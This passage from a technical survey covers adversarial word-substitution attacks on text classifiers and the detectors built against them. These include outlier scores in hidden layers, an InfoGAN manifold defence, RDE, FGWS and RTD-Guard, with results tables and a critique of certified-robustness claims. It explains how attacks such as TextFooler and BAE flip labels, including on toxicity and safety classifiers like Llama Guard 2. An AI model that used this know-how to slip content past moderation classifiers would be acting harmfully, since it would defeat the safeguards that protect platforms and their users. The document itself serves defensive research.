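Chiang and Lee combined their two findings in a detector that sorts texts into ordinary, attacked and foreign. It first labels a text foreign if its layer 2 score is below that of 95% of ordinary texts. It then labels a remaining text attacked if the classifier's confidence falls below a threshold set in the same way. With BERT, the detector sorted 91% of texts correctly when the ordinary texts were IMDB reviews, the attack was TextFooler and the foreign texts came from AG-News or SST-2. It sorted only 53% correctly, compared with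 33% for guessing, when the ordinary texts were news items, the attack was BAE and the foreign texts came from Yelp.

### Distance from the region of natural texts

Nguyen and Luu tested the off-manifold conjecture without assuming that feature vectors form Gaussian clouds. They trained a generative model to produce feature vectors like those of natural texts, then measured the distance from a text's vector to the nearest one the model can produce.

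The model is based on a generative adversarial network, which consists of two networks trained against each other. The generator turns random numbers into artificial feature vectors, and the discriminator is trained to distinguish these from real ones. A standard generator is a continuous function that takes its random numbers from a single connected space, so its outputs also form a single connected region. Earlier studies had found that language models' vectors form separate clusters, and a standard generator can cover several clusters only by also producing vectors in the gaps between them.

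InfoGAN, the variant that Nguyen and Luu used, adds a code $c$ that takes one of a fixed number of values. The generator $G(u, c)$ receives both the random numbers $u$ and the code, so each value of $c$ can correspond to a separate piece of the region. Another network, $Q$, looks at a vector and estimates which code it belongs to. With $R$ for the discriminator's estimate of the probability that a vector is real, and $r$ for the frequencies of the codes, the training objective is

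$$\min_{G,Q,r}\max_{R}\; \mathbb{E}\big[\ln R(z)\big] + \mathbb{E}\big[\ln\big(1-R(G(u,c))\big)\big] - \lambda\,\mathbb{E}\big[\ln Q(c \mid G(u,c))\big] + \mathbb{E}\big[H(Q(\cdot \mid z),\, r)\big]$$

The first two terms train the generator and discriminator against each other. The third rewards the generator for making the code recognisable from the vector, which encourages different codes to produce different pieces. In the last term, $H$ is the cross-entropy between the codes that $Q$ assigns to real vectors and the frequencies $r$. This term adjusts the frequencies to match the real data, so those of unneeded codes fall towards zero.

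To measure the distance for a feature vector $z$, they let $Q$ choose the most likely code $c_z$, draw $k$ sets of random numbers, and keep the generated vector closest to $z$:

$$d_G(z) = \min_{1 \le i \le k} \big\| z - G(u_i, c_z) \big\|$$

Drawing more samples can only bring the nearest generated vector closer. But Nguyen and Luu suspect that when $k$ is very large, the samples also include unlikely values of $u$, for which the generator may produce vectors that no natural text would have.

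Nguyen and Luu compared three versions of IMDB test reviews: the originals, versions altered by BERT-Attack, and versions in which random words were swapped for synonyms. On average, the random swaps changed the same share of words as the attack. For BERT, RoBERTa and XLNet, the distances of the randomly altered reviews were distributed almost exactly like those of the originals, while the attacked reviews lay clearly further away. None of these reviews were in the generator's training data, so the small distances of the originals don't come from overfitting. Nguyen and Luu published the distances only as plots, without an AUC or averages, so it is hard to judge how much the distributions overlap.

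### Moving a text back before classifying it

Nguyen and Luu used this result to build a defence called Textual Manifold-based Defense. It replaces the feature vector of every incoming text with the nearest generated vector and classifies that instead. If an attack has moved a text away from the natural region, the replacement should bring it back, ideally to the side of the decision boundary where it started.

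The table shows accuracy under attack, in per cent, without and with the defence. Each figure comes from 1,000 test texts.

| Model and dataset | PWWS | TextFooler | BERT-Attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, AG-News | 39.2 → 70.0 | 27.9 → 50.0 | 39.0 → 55.2 |
| BERT, IMDB | 6.5 → 38.7 | 2.3 → 44.2 | 1.0 → 33.7 |
| BERT, Yelp | 13.7 → 36.8 | 10.5 → 40.9 | 2.8 → 28.6 |
| RoBERTa, AG-News | 44.1 → 68.3 | 34.5 → 54.0 | 44.5 → 56.7 |
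| RoBERTa, IMDB | 4.4 → 60.5 | 1.0 → 66.8 | 0.1 → 51.6 |
| RoBERTa, Yelp | 37.0 → 68.9 | 20.1 → 70.9 | 9.0 → 51.0 |

With XLNet included, the defence did better than three others in 23 of 27 comparisons. It lowered accuracy on unaltered texts by no more than 0.23 percentage points for these models. It also increased the time to classify 1,000 reviews from 27 to 56 seconds. It was less effective for the larger version of BERT on AG-News, where accuracy under BERT-Attack rose only from 26.2% to 30.0% and accuracy on unaltered texts fell from 94.6% to 92.8%.

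Randomness is unlikely to explain most of the defence's benefit. The defence draws new random numbers each time, so its answers vary slightly, which could hinder an attacker who needs consistent answers to compare probabilities. But when Nguyen and Luu replaced InfoGAN with a standard generator that covers a single connected region, the defence hardly worked, even though it was still random. On IMDB with BERT-Attack, BERT's accuracy was 4.3% instead of 33.7%, and RoBERTa's was 2.9% instead of 51.6%.

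The standard generator reproduced natural vectors only slightly less accurately than InfoGAN, with an average distance of 3.7 for BERT compared with 3.1. It may have protected the classifier much less because, unlike InfoGAN, it cannot leave a gap between positive and negative reviews. Its vectors form one connected region, so if that region covers both kinds of review, it must also include vectors between them. An attacked text that has just crossed the decision boundary can closely match one of these and keep its wrong label. This explanation is an inference, since Nguyen and Luu did not check where the attacked vectors lay. If it is correct, many attacked reviews are far from natural ones because they lie between the positive and negative reviews.

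### What the random swaps leave open

The randomly altered reviews show that swapping a few words doesn't by itself move a text away from the natural region. Nguyen and Luu go further and treat the experiment as evidence for the off-manifold conjecture. However, the attacked reviews differ from the randomly altered ones in other ways besides their distance from that region.

An attacker chooses edits for their effect on the classifier. The random swaps were chosen without regard to that effect, so most of them probably didn't change the predicted label. BERT-Attack also takes its substitutes from a masked language model, whereas the random swaps used synonyms.

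Two explanations therefore fit the result equally well. Attacks may push texts out of the natural region in a direction that natural texts never take, or they may carry texts from one label towards the other, through an area where natural texts are rare but do exist. Random swaps would leave a text close to its starting point in either case.

The invented two-dimensional classifier from the discussion of outliers, whose labels A and B had means at $(-3, 0)$ and $(3, 0)$, illustrates the problem. A random swap might move the clean text from $(-2.5, 0.4)$ to $(-2.3, 0.5)$, where its squared distance from A's mean is an ordinary 0.74. The attack that stopped early moved the text to $(0.2, 0.5)$, where its squared distance from B's mean is 8.1. Someone who compared only these two texts would conclude that attacks produce outliers and random swaps don't.

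But in this example, about one in 740 natural A texts also lies on B's side of the boundary, so the classifier mislabels it. These texts lie an average of 0.28 past the boundary, and their squared distance from B's mean averages 8.5. Though unaltered, they are slightly more unusual than the attacked text.

Unaltered reviews that the classifier gets wrong would be a better control. If attacked reviews lay further from the natural region than these errors did, at equal classifier confidence, the attack would have done more than move reviews across the boundary between labels. If the distances were the same, crossing the boundary would be enough to explain them. Random word swaps that flip the label would also be a useful control, because they alter the text without searching for swaps that fool the classifier.

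### Comparisons with natural errors

A limited search found no study that compares attacked texts with natural errors in a classifier's hidden layers. The nearest is Nguyen-Son, Hidano and colleagues (2021), in *SEPP*, who compared them by the probabilities that different classifiers assign. They took an attacked film review and a natural error, both of them negative reviews that a convolutional network had labelled positive, and gave them to four other classifiers:

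| Review | Convolutional network | Four other classifiers |
|---|---|---|
| Attacked with PWWS | 68% positive | 67% to 89% negative |
| Natural error | 58% positive | 88% to 95% negative |

For both attacked texts and natural errors, one classifier was wrong, was only moderately confident and disagreed with all the others. Nguyen-Son and colleagues then trained a detector that treats the two as a single group. Its inputs are the gaps between the victim classifier's probability and those of the others, plus the number of classifiers that disagree. When it detects a misclassified text, the system averages the other classifiers' predictions. This raised accuracy on a set of attacked IMDB reviews from 22.9% to 94.0%.

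The detector's success suggests that the two kinds of mistake produce similar classifier outputs. Their hidden representations may still differ, because two texts can get identical probabilities even when their feature vectors are far apart.

Another experiment suggests that crossing between labels is only part of the explanation. In *Residue-Based Natural Language Adversarial Attack Detection*, Raina and Gales (2022) used principal component analysis to sort the directions in feature space by how much ordinary texts vary along them. The classifier's accuracy depended mostly on the first few directions. They predicted that an attack would have to move a text along those directions to flip its label, but would also move it along directions the classifier hardly uses, a side effect they call residue.

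In one experiment on a classifier that sorts tweets into six emotions, researchers kept only five neighbouring directions of the hidden representations at a time and measured how well a simple linear detector could find texts altered with the PWWS attack. The detector worked best with roughly the fifth to the tenth direction, while the classifier worked best with the first ones. The information that reveals an attack is therefore at least partly separate from the information that determines the label.

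Their results on other datasets also support this. They seem to have paired every test text with an altered version, whether or not the change flipped the classifier's label. On AG-News, the detector reached an F1 score of 0.95. With equal numbers of altered and unaltered texts, it must have found at least 90% of the altered ones to score that high, but the swaps had fooled the classifier on only 65% of the items it originally got right. The detector must therefore have also found many altered texts that the classifier still labeled correctly, so it can't have relied only on the move across the boundary.

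However, this attack could replace unusually many words, up to 40 in a news item, and the median item has 44. That much odd wording may leave traces that a few replacements would not. The detector also learned from examples of attacked texts, so it could use a small but consistent shift that wouldn't make any single text an outlier.

### How a small edit could have a large effect

Swapping a few words for synonyms has no visible effect on a text's hidden representations in the first nine layers, but a clear effect after that. Researchers' measurements explain part of this pattern, and the rest of the explanation is conjecture.

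Word swaps change a classifier's input embeddings much more than is needed to fool it. On the tweet classifier, Raina and Gales compared word swaps with an artificial attack that adjusts the input embeddings directly, without producing real words. The two flipped similar shares of labels, 77% and 73%, but the swaps changed the embeddings by about nine times as much in total. The swaps also left more residue in the feature vector, with an average shift of 1.2 standard deviations per direction, compared with 0.7 for the artificial attack. Raina and Gales suggest that larger errors at the input propagate through the layers and cause the larger residue, but they did not measure the layers in between.

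A simple approximation describes what the layers might do. Let $\delta_l$ be the difference between the altered and the original text's vectors after layer $l$. If the difference is small, each layer multiplies it by a matrix $J_l$, the layer's derivative:

$$\delta_{12} \approx J_{12}\,J_{11}\cdots J_1\,\delta_0$$

Whether the difference grows or shrinks depends on its direction. If every layer stretches it by 30%, it is 23 times as long after twelve layers, but if every layer shrinks it by 10%, only 28% of it remains. A random word swap is unlikely to move the text in a direction that the layers stretch. An attacker tests hundreds of substitutes and keeps those that change the output most, which favours swaps that the layers amplify. This would explain why random swaps had so little effect in Nguyen and Luu's experiment. It also fits Jin and colleagues' earlier finding that reviews altered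 to fool one classifier seldom fool another, because a different classifier would stretch different directions. However, a word swap may be too large a change for the approximation to be accurate.

The change at layer 10 might also occur because ordinary texts draw closer together, even if attacked texts are no farther from their originals. The Gaussian score measures a text's position relative to the spread of ordinary texts, and that spread differs from layer to layer. Training pushes the last layers to place texts with the same label close together, which could make attacked texts start to look unusual.

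How far apart the labels are probably matters as well. In the early layers, the means for positive and negative reviews may nearly coincide, so a text between them would be typical. It can become an outlier only once the two groups have moved apart. If this is right, natural errors should also begin to look unusual at about layer 10.

Chiang and Lee's experiment can't distinguish these possibilities, because they deliberately never included an attacked text together with its original. That was sensible for testing a detector, but it means they compared groups of texts and didn't measure how far each text moved. Measuring the distance between each attacked text and its original at every layer, and comparing it with the spread of ordinary texts at that layer, would show whether the shift grows or the spread shrinks.

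Furniturewala and Zubiaga (2025) provide some evidence about the middle layers in *Towards Inclusive Toxic Content Moderation*. They attacked classifiers of toxic comments by following gradients in the input embeddings and then switching to the nearest real tokens. They then checked whether the classifier recovered when they disabled attention heads one at a time. Attention heads are the parts of a layer that determine which other tokens each token takes information from.

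On ToxiGen, a dataset of machine-written statements about minority groups, the attack had reduced accuracy to nearly zero on the texts where it succeeded. Disabling a single attention head restored 23.6 percentage points of accuracy for BERT and 23.5 for RoBERTa. The head was in layer 9 for BERT and layer 6 for RoBERTa, which are the tenth and seventh layers if numbering starts from zero, as it usually does. BERT's head is about where Chiang and Lee saw attacked texts begin to stand out, but RoBERTa's is earlier, so an attack may take effect some layers before the text's score looks unusual.

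The recoveries were larger on Jigsaw, a collection of comments written by people (70.4 points for RoBERTa), but they are harder to interpret. Of the 7,400 comments that Furniturewala and Zubiaga attacked, only 583 were toxic, so at least three-quarters of the 2,415 successful attacks on RoBERTa must have made it label a harmless comment toxic. Disabling a head that helps to recognise toxicity would correct many of those mistakes whether or not the attack worked through that head. It also lowered RoBERTa's accuracy on unaltered comments, half of them toxic, from 79.9% to 68.3%.

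### Classifiers built on large decoder-only models

All the outlier measurements described here used BERT or similar models, most with about 110 million parameters. Many newer classifiers are decoder-only language models, which process a text from left to right and output the label as the next word. A limited search found no study from 2025 or 2026 that measured, layer by layer, whether attacked texts are outliers in such a model.

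The closest evidence again comes from Furniturewala and Zubiaga, who also tested Llama Guard 2, Meta's 8-billion-parameter decoder-only safety classifier. It labels a text "safe" or "unsafe". Disabling one of its 1,024 attention heads restored 37.3 percentage points of accuracy on attacked ToxiGen statements. An attack on a much larger model can therefore also depend heavily on a single component, but this result doesn't show whether the attacked statements had unusual hidden representations.

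Repeating the earlier experiments on such a model would require some changes. In a decoder-only model, a token takes information only from the tokens before it, so a marker at the start has the same vector for every text. The last token's vector is the natural replacement. Nguyen and Luu used it for XLNet and found the same separation between attacked and natural reviews, although XLNet, unlike Llama Guard 2, can use the words on both sides of a token. Llama Guard 2 also has 32 layers instead of twelve, and its last layers must produce a word, so attacked texts might begin to stand out at a different depth, or not at all.

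## Why these attacks are the target of detection, and how well outlier scores find them

A defender can train a classifier to resist attacks, prove that certain edits can't change its label, or detect attacked texts and handle them separately. Researchers who build detectors test them mostly on word-level attacks, partly for security reasons and partly for convenience.

### Discarding a text instead of correcting it

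Yoo and colleagues argue that it is sometimes better to discard an attacked text than to label it correctly. For example, a company might classify reviews automatically to learn what its customers think. An altered review planted by a manipulator carries no information about customers, so even the correct label would distort the count. If a detector finds the review, the company can leave it out.

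This argument applies to a manipulator who wants shoppers to read one opinion and software to count the opposite one. It doesn't apply to fake praise, which needs no adversarial attack.

Spam filters and moderation systems need a decision on every message, so they can't discard the suspicious ones. A detector lets them send those messages to a person or a more robust classifier, while ordinary messages go to the usual one. Yoo and colleagues mention this routing as a way to avoid the loss of accuracy on ordinary texts that adversarial training usually causes.

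### The cost of robust training and the limits of guarantees

Adversarial training adds attacked texts with their correct labels to the training data, and generating those texts can take a long time. Yoo and colleagues needed up to 44 hours to attack 5,000 IMDB reviews with TF-adjusted. At that rate, one pass through the 25,000 training reviews would take about nine days. *Bridging Robustness and Generalization Against Word Substitution Attacks in NLP* (Bouri and Saoud, 2025) reports that attacks that use gradients take less time, but training still takes much longer than usual.

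Bouri and Saoud propose a cheaper method that limits how strongly a classifier can react to any change in its input. For each output $i$ and each input number $j$, they compute an upper bound $M_{ij}$ on the size of the derivative over all permitted inputs. If an attacker changes the input embeddings by $\delta$, the output can move by at most

$$|F_i(x+\delta) - F_i(x)| \le \sum_j M_{ij}\,|\delta_j|$$

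If the score for the correct label is 2 higher than any other, and the permitted word swaps can move each score by at most 0.8, the gap can shrink by at most 1.6, so no permitted combination of swaps changes the label. Training with a penalty on the sum of the $M_{ij}$ makes these limits tighter.

The guarantee covers only the swaps the defender has assumed. Bouri and Saoud assume the attacker picks from the eight nearest neighbours of each word, within a fixed distance in the embedding space. They criticise earlier guarantees for assuming that the defender knows the attacker's synonyms, but their own has the same limitation because it doesn't cover synonyms from other sources. Their method also doesn't handle inserted or deleted words.

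The published "certified" accuracies are also not guarantees. Bouri and Saoud claim 84.3% certified accuracy on IMDB, but their table gives this figure as the accuracy under PSO, an attack that searches with a swarm of candidate texts. An attack can fail to find a harmful swap even when one exists.

Bouri, Erradi and Saoud (2026), in *S-GBT*, extend the method by also limiting the second derivatives, with bounds $T_{ijk}$:

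$$|F_i(x+\delta) - F_i(x)| \le \sum_j M_{ij}\,|\delta_j| + \frac{1}{2}\sum_{j,k} T_{ijk}\,|\delta_j|\,|\delta_k|$$

They describe the result as a tighter guarantee, but for any given classifier the extra term can only loosen it. $M$ already limits the slope everywhere, so the first sum is a valid limit by itself. Any benefit has to come from training, which pushes both sets of bounds down.

Their headline result is 90.7% accuracy under attack on Yahoo Answers, a dataset of questions in ten topics, compared with 67.3% for the 2025 method. The new figure covers only texts that the classifier labelled correctly before the attack, and the classifier's accuracy on unaltered texts was 63.3%. Under attack, it therefore labelled about $0.907 \times 0.633$, or 57%, of all texts correctly. The older figures seem to include all texts, since they never exceed the accuracy on unaltered ones. If so, the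 new method did worse than the old one in all twelve combinations of classifier, dataset and attack.

Robust training can still work well without a guarantee. In Bouri and Saoud's tests, TextFooler reduced an ordinary BERT classifier's accuracy on IMDB from 92.1% to 10.3%, but a BERT classifier trained with their penalty kept 90.6% accuracy under the same attack. If others can reproduce this, a defender who only wants correct labels may not need a detector for TextFooler, though a company that wants to discard manipulated reviews would still need one.

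### Why the tests use word-level attacks

Zhu and colleagues give nearly the same reasons as Bouri and Saoud for concentrating on synonym swaps. Spell-checkers can remove misspellings, and rewriting whole sentences often changes their meaning, while word swaps succeed often and read naturally.

The evidence for the last claim is weaker than this suggests, because the high success rates and the natural wording come mostly from different attacks. TextFooler often succeeds but produces clumsy text, while TF-adjusted preserves meaning fairly well but rarely succeeds. The results for Charmer also showed that correcting the spelling does not make misspellings harmless.

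Zhu and colleagues cite no incidents or measurements to support their claim that word-level attacks are the most prevalent threat in production. The spam and phishing cases described earlier involved added words and zero-width characters, not synonyms. Word-level attacks can also be slow. PWWS averaged 1,681 queries per IMDB review in Yoo and colleagues' benchmark.

Convenience explains much of the remaining focus on word-level attacks. The TextAttack library contains working versions of the main ones, and Yoo and colleagues used it to produce a public collection of attacked texts so that others wouldn't have to spend days generating their own. Chiang and Lee used that collection in 2022, as did Zhu and colleagues in 2026. Swapping one word for another also keeps the number of words the same and gives each position a short list of options, which simplifies the search for a successful attack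 and the mathematics of robustness guarantees. As a result, researchers still judge new detectors by four attacks from 2019 and 2020.

### How to fit a density that survives outliers

Yoo and colleagues' detector, robust density estimation (RDE), scores a text by the density of its feature vector $z$ under a Gaussian fitted to the training vectors of its predicted label. It needs the classifier's feature vectors but no examples of attacks.

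Fitting the Gaussian directly to BERT's 768 numbers causes a numerical problem. In some directions, the training vectors hardly vary at all, with variances of around $10^{-12}$. The squared Mahalanobis distance divides each squared deviation by the variance in its direction, so an error of only 0.001 in the estimated mean adds

$$\frac{(10^{-3})^2}{10^{-12}} = 10^6$$

to the distance. Such errors are realistic. In a test with artificial Gaussian data of 768 dimensions, the relative error in the mean was still around 0.001 with 16,384 samples.

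RDE therefore starts by reducing the number of dimensions with kernel principal component analysis (kernel PCA). Ordinary PCA finds the directions in which the data vary most and drops the others. Kernel PCA does the same after a non-linear transformation, so it can also capture curved patterns. It describes a vector by its similarity to each training vector,

$$k(z_i, z) = e^{-\gamma\|z_i - z\|^2}$$

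which is 1 for identical vectors and falls towards 0 as they move apart. The constant $\gamma$ sets how quickly it falls. From the similarities among the training vectors, the method works out sets of weights $\alpha^{(p)}$ that capture as much of the variation as possible. Apart from a correction that centres the data, the new coordinates are

$$c_p(z) = \sum_{i=1}^{N} \alpha_i^{(p)}\, k(z_i, z)$$

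Yoo and colleagues keep 100 coordinates. They use only 8,000 training texts because the similarity table has an entry for every pair of texts, so 8,000 texts already require 64 million entries.

The remaining difficulty is that some training texts are themselves outliers. In two-dimensional plots of BERT's features for SST-2, a few sentences lay among those of the opposite label and others were scattered far from both groups. These texts pull the estimated mean towards them and inflate the covariance. The minimum covariance determinant (MCD) method avoids this by using only the most compact subset of the data. Among all subsets $H$ of $h$ vectors, it looks for the one whose covariance matrix has the smallest determinant:

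$$\min_{|H| = h} \det \Sigma_H$$

The determinant measures the volume of the Gaussian cloud, so minimizing it gives the tightest cloud that contains $h$ of the vectors. There are too many subsets to try them all, so the usual algorithm starts with a random one, computes its mean and covariance, replaces it with the $h$ vectors nearest to that mean, and repeats until the subset stops changing. RDE uses slightly more than half of the training vectors for each label.

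For example, in one dimension, the training values 1, 2, 3, 4 and 40 have a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 16.8, so a new value of 12 looks typical. The four values closest together, 1 to 4, have a mean of 2.5 and a standard deviation of 1.3. Measured against these, 12 is more than seven standard deviations from the mean.

For a text classifier, the vectors that MCD leaves out probably include many training texts from the sparse area between labels. Without them, the method treats that area as emptier than it is. This should help it find attacks that stop just past the decision boundary, but it also makes ambivalent ordinary texts look more suspicious.

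### Thirty combinations of dataset, attack and classifier

Yoo and colleagues tested RDE on BERT and RoBERTa with four datasets and four attacks, except the TF-adjusted attack on SST-2. They compared it with a Gaussian fitted directly to the feature vectors, a word-frequency detector called FGWS, and a detector that uses a language model's perplexity. RDE had the highest AUC in 29 of the 30 combinations of model, dataset and attack. The table shows the AUCs for BERT. The kernel PCA row uses a Gaussian without MCD.

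| Detector | IMDB, TextFooler | IMDB, PWWS | IMDB, BAE | IMDB, TF-adjusted | SST-2, TextFooler | SST-2, PWWS | SST-2, BAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.769 | 0.717 | 0.673 | 0.679 | 0.731 | 0.734 | 0.670 |
| FGWS | 0.871 | 0.908 | 0.709 | 0.784 | 0.736 | 0.867 | 0.603 |
| Direct Gaussian | 0.945 | 0.924 | 0.937 | 0.953 | 0.798 | 0.784 | 0.768 |
| Kernel PCA | 0.968 | 0.946 | 0.958 | 0.976 | 0.863 | 0.846 | 0.806 |
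| RDE | 0.977 | 0.952 | 0.969 | 0.987 | 0.877 | 0.866 | 0.810 |

Kernel PCA accounts for most of RDE's improvement over the direct Gaussian, and MCD adds a little more. Replacing kernel PCA with ordinary PCA lowered the AUCs on IMDB by about 1.5 percentage points. The direct Gaussian is also unreliable. Its AUC for TextFooler on Yelp was 0.665 with BERT, compared with 0.964 for RDE, but the two were almost equal with RoBERTa. A numerical failure would explain this pattern better than a difference between the attacked texts would.

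All the detectors that use feature vectors did much worse on SST-2. At a false positive rate of 10%, RDE found 66% of the TextFooler attacks on BERT, 54% of the PWWS attacks and 48% of the BAE attacks. Yoo and colleagues suspect that the short sentences are the cause. One word can determine the sentiment of a short sentence, so ordinary sentences may also lie closer to the boundary than long reviews, which would make attacks stand out less.

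On IMDB, RDE did best against TF-adjusted, the attack with the strictest limits on what it may change, so odd wording is unlikely to explain the high scores. If the attack's few successes started close to the decision boundary and stopped just past it, they lie where the density is low, unlike most of the ordinary reviews used for comparison. The classifier's confidence directly reflects closeness to the boundary, and in Chiang and Lee's IMDB tests it did about as well as RDE against the other three attacks.

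### An indirect comparison with natural errors

The high AUCs also provide some evidence about whether attacked texts are more unusual than unaltered texts that the classifier gets wrong. Yoo and colleagues describe drawing the ordinary group from the whole test set, which includes such natural errors. BERT's accuracy on IMDB was 91.9%, so about 8.1% of the ordinary reviews should be errors. The AUC is then a weighted average,

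$$\text{AUC} = 0.919\,a + 0.081\,b$$

where $a$ is the chance that an attacked review looks more suspicious than a correctly labelled one, and $b$ is the chance that it looks more suspicious than a natural error. Since $a$ can't exceed 1, an AUC of 0.977 for TextFooler requires $b$ to be at least 0.72. For TF-adjusted, the minimum is 0.84. For PWWS it is only 0.41, which would be consistent with no difference at all.

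By this calculation, reviews attacked with TextFooler or TF-adjusted were more unusual than most natural errors. This may reflect the classifier's confidence rather than a trace left by the attacks themselves. The classifier makes some natural errors with high confidence, and their feature vectors lie well inside the cloud for the wrong label, which gives them a high density score. Attacks that stop early produce vectors near the edge of the cloud. An AUC for the whole group can't correct for this difference in confidence.

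The calculation also depends on the ordinary group containing 8% errors. Zhu and colleagues, who used the same benchmark, report that BERT's accuracy on IMDB is 99.0%. If that figure describes the ordinary texts in the benchmark, they include very few errors, and we can't use the AUCs to answer this question.

### Rare words and perplexity

Frequency-guided word substitutions (FGWS) is a detector from Mozes and colleagues, who noticed in 2021 that the substitutes in attacked texts are usually rarer than the words they replace. As Liu and colleagues describe it, FGWS replaces every word below a certain frequency with a more common synonym, queries the classifier again, and flags the text if the confidence changes by more than a threshold. In the invented review from the TextFooler example, it might turn "a muted, slow muddle" back into "a dull, slow mess". The classifier's label would then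 return to negative, exposing the attack.

The frequency limit is hard to set. Liu and colleagues looked up some of the words in Alzantot's attacks and found that "horrific" is about eight times rarer than "terrible", and "regarded" about eight times rarer than "considered". But "regarded" is nearly as common as "runner", a word an attack had replaced, so a limit high enough to catch "regarded" would also affect many ordinary words. Yoo and colleagues used attacked examples to choose a separate limit for each attack, an advantage RDE didn't have.

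FGWS works best against PWWS. It had a higher true positive rate than RDE on five of the 30 combinations, all of them PWWS attacks. On SST-2 with BERT, for example, it detected 80% of the attacks and RDE detected 54%. PWWS takes its substitutes from WordNet without regard to how common they are, and FGWS also searches WordNet for synonyms, so FGWS can often reverse the swap.

The AUC of FGWS on IMDB falls to 0.71 for BAE and 0.78 for TF-adjusted because those attacks insert fewer rare words for it to detect. BAE uses the substitutes to which a masked language model assigns the highest probability in context, and these tend to be common words. TF-adjusted accepts only words very close to the original. RDE's AUC hardly changes across the same attacks because RDE doesn't depend on how rare the new words are.

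The perplexity of a text is based on an average over its $n$ tokens:

$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ln p(w_i \mid w_1, \dots, w_{i-1})\right)$$

Yoo and colleagues computed perplexity with GPT-2. For TextFooler attacks on BERT, its AUC was 0.91 on AG-News but only 0.77 on IMDB. Much of the difference is probably because perplexity averages log-probability over all the words in a text. TextFooler changes about ten words in a typical text from either dataset, but a news item has 44 words and a review has 161. If each swap lowers the log-probability by 5, ten swaps multiply the perplexity of the news item by 3.1 but that of the review by only 1.4, which is hard to distinguish from the ordinary differences between reviews.

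Liu and colleagues also tried a language model, but they multiplied the word probabilities without averaging. Longer texts therefore score lower regardless of content, and the detector did no better than chance.

### Misspellings and failed attacks

RDE also works on misspellings, although less well. Yoo and colleagues tested it on 3,000 texts altered with Pruthi and colleagues' character-level attack. For BERT, the AUC was 0.910 on IMDB and 0.909 on AG-News, compared with 0.550 and 0.713 for perplexity. The feature vectors can therefore reveal attacks that don't involve synonyms.

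Attacks that fail to change the label are harder to detect. The main benchmark leaves them out, but Yoo and colleagues included them in another experiment. The results barely changed for TextFooler and PWWS, which seldom fail, but the AUC dropped drastically for BAE and TF-adjusted. If failed attempts were scored just like ordinary texts, the expected AUC on IMDB for TF-adjusted, which succeeds on 11% of reviews, would be $0.11 \times 0.987 + 0.89 \times 0.5$, or about 0.55. For BAE, which succeeds on 64%, it would be about 0.80.

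A filter that only has to label texts correctly can ignore failed attempts. But the argument for discarding manipulated reviews also applies to failed attempts, as Yoo and colleagues acknowledge, because a failed attempt isn't a genuine customer's opinion either. RDE is therefore least useful for discarding manipulated reviews, the purpose that most distinguishes detection from correct labeling.

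### Detectors trained on attacked texts

Liu and colleagues trained two detectors on examples of the attacks the detectors had to find. One is a logistic regression on the local intrinsic dimensionality (LID) values from BERT's layers. The other, MDRE, combines nearest-neighbour distances from four language models. They used 80% of the texts for training and the rest for testing, with equal numbers of attacked texts and originals, so guessing gives an accuracy of 0.5.

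The attacks targeted BERT, trained on either IMDB or MultiNLI (also known as MNLI), a dataset of sentence pairs. The character-level attack made random typos, up to 256 in a review. The word-level attack was a faster version of the genetic algorithm. The phrase-level attack translated texts into other languages and back, and kept versions that changed the label. The tests also covered FGWS and DISP, which uses a trained network to find and repair altered words.

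| Detector | IMDB, typos | IMDB, words | IMDB, phrases | MultiNLI, typos | MultiNLI, words | MultiNLI, phrases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DISP | 0.89 | 0.77 | – | 0.75 | 0.61 | – |
| FGWS | – | 0.80 | – | – | 0.61 | – |
| LID | 0.91 | 0.84 | 0.91 | 0.73 | 0.58 | 0.61 |
| MDRE | 0.92 | 0.76 | 0.95 | 0.70 | 0.63 | 0.68 |

On word swaps, LID is below both older detectors on MultiNLI, and MDRE is below both on IMDB. For these attacks, the table therefore doesn't support Liu and colleagues' conclusion that both of their detectors beat the older ones except on MultiNLI typos. No detector did much better than chance on MultiNLI word swaps, even with attacked examples to learn from. Liu and colleagues attribute the low MultiNLI figures partly to the test texts, which come from different sources than the training texts, so ordinary ones may look unusual too. The texts are also short, averaging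 34 words.

The high accuracy on phrases may come mostly from recognising machine-translated English, because every attacked text in that test had been machine-translated and none of the ordinary ones had. Adding translated texts that kept their label would have shown whether the detector was recognising attacks or translation.

Several classifiers often agree that a review's label has changed after the phrase-level attack, so the translation may really have changed the sentiment. Liu and colleagues retrained BERT with a different random seed, and it correctly labelled 70% of the IMDB reviews whose word swaps had fooled the first version. RoBERTa correctly labelled 87%. But on the translated reviews, the retrained BERT was right only 18% of the time and RoBERTa 32%.

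At least on IMDB, word swaps also seem harder to detect than typos when the detector uses a model other than the attacked classifier. When MDRE used only one language model, its accuracy on word swaps was 0.75 with BERT and between 0.60 and 0.69 with the other three. For typos, another model, BART, did as well as BERT. This agrees with the finding that word-level attacks exploit weaknesses specific to one classifier, so a detector may need that classifier's hidden representations. On MultiNLI, however, BERT was no better than the others for word swaps.

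### RTD-Guard and other detectors that alter the text

RTD-Guard, the 2026 detector from Zhu and colleagues, doesn't use hidden representations at all. It relies on the discriminator from ELECTRA, a language model whose training resembles an attack. During that training, a small network replaces about 15% of the tokens in each text with plausible alternatives, and the discriminator learns to tell which tokens are replacements. Zhu and colleagues use it without further training:

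1. The discriminator gives each token a probability of being a replacement.
2. RTD-Guard masks the five tokens with the highest probabilities.
3. It queries the victim classifier with the original text and the masked one, and squares the change in confidence for the original prediction.
4. It flags the text if the result is above 0.09, which means that the confidence changed by more than 0.3.

In one example, an attack changed "fraud squad chief" to "hoax battalion leiter" in a news item about an email scam, and the classifier's label changed from Science/Technology (97% confidence) to World (54%). The discriminator flagged most of the altered tokens, and masking them restored the original label at 96%.

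Zhu and colleagues compared RTD-Guard with RDE and two other detectors that alter the text, WDR and GradMask. WDR deletes each word in turn and trains a classifier on the resulting changes in confidence, which requires attacked examples and one query per word. GradMask uses gradients to find and mask the words that matter most to the prediction. The table shows AUCs for BERT on IMDB, and its last column gives the time in seconds to process 2,444 news items.

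| Detector | TextFooler | PWWS | BAE | TF-adjusted | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RDE | 0.966 | 0.945 | 0.956 | 0.980 | 64 |
| WDR | 0.959 | 0.953 | 0.957 | 0.968 | 384 |
| GradMask | 0.960 | 0.956 | 0.952 | 0.959 | 168 |
| RTD-Guard | 0.983 | 0.980 | 0.981 | 0.965 | 35 |

RTD-Guard had the best AUC in eleven of twelve combinations across IMDB, AG-News and Yelp. The exception was TF-adjusted on IMDB, where RDE did better. This fits how the two methods work, since a change as small as "film" to "films" is hard for the discriminator to detect but can still move the feature vector into a sparse area.

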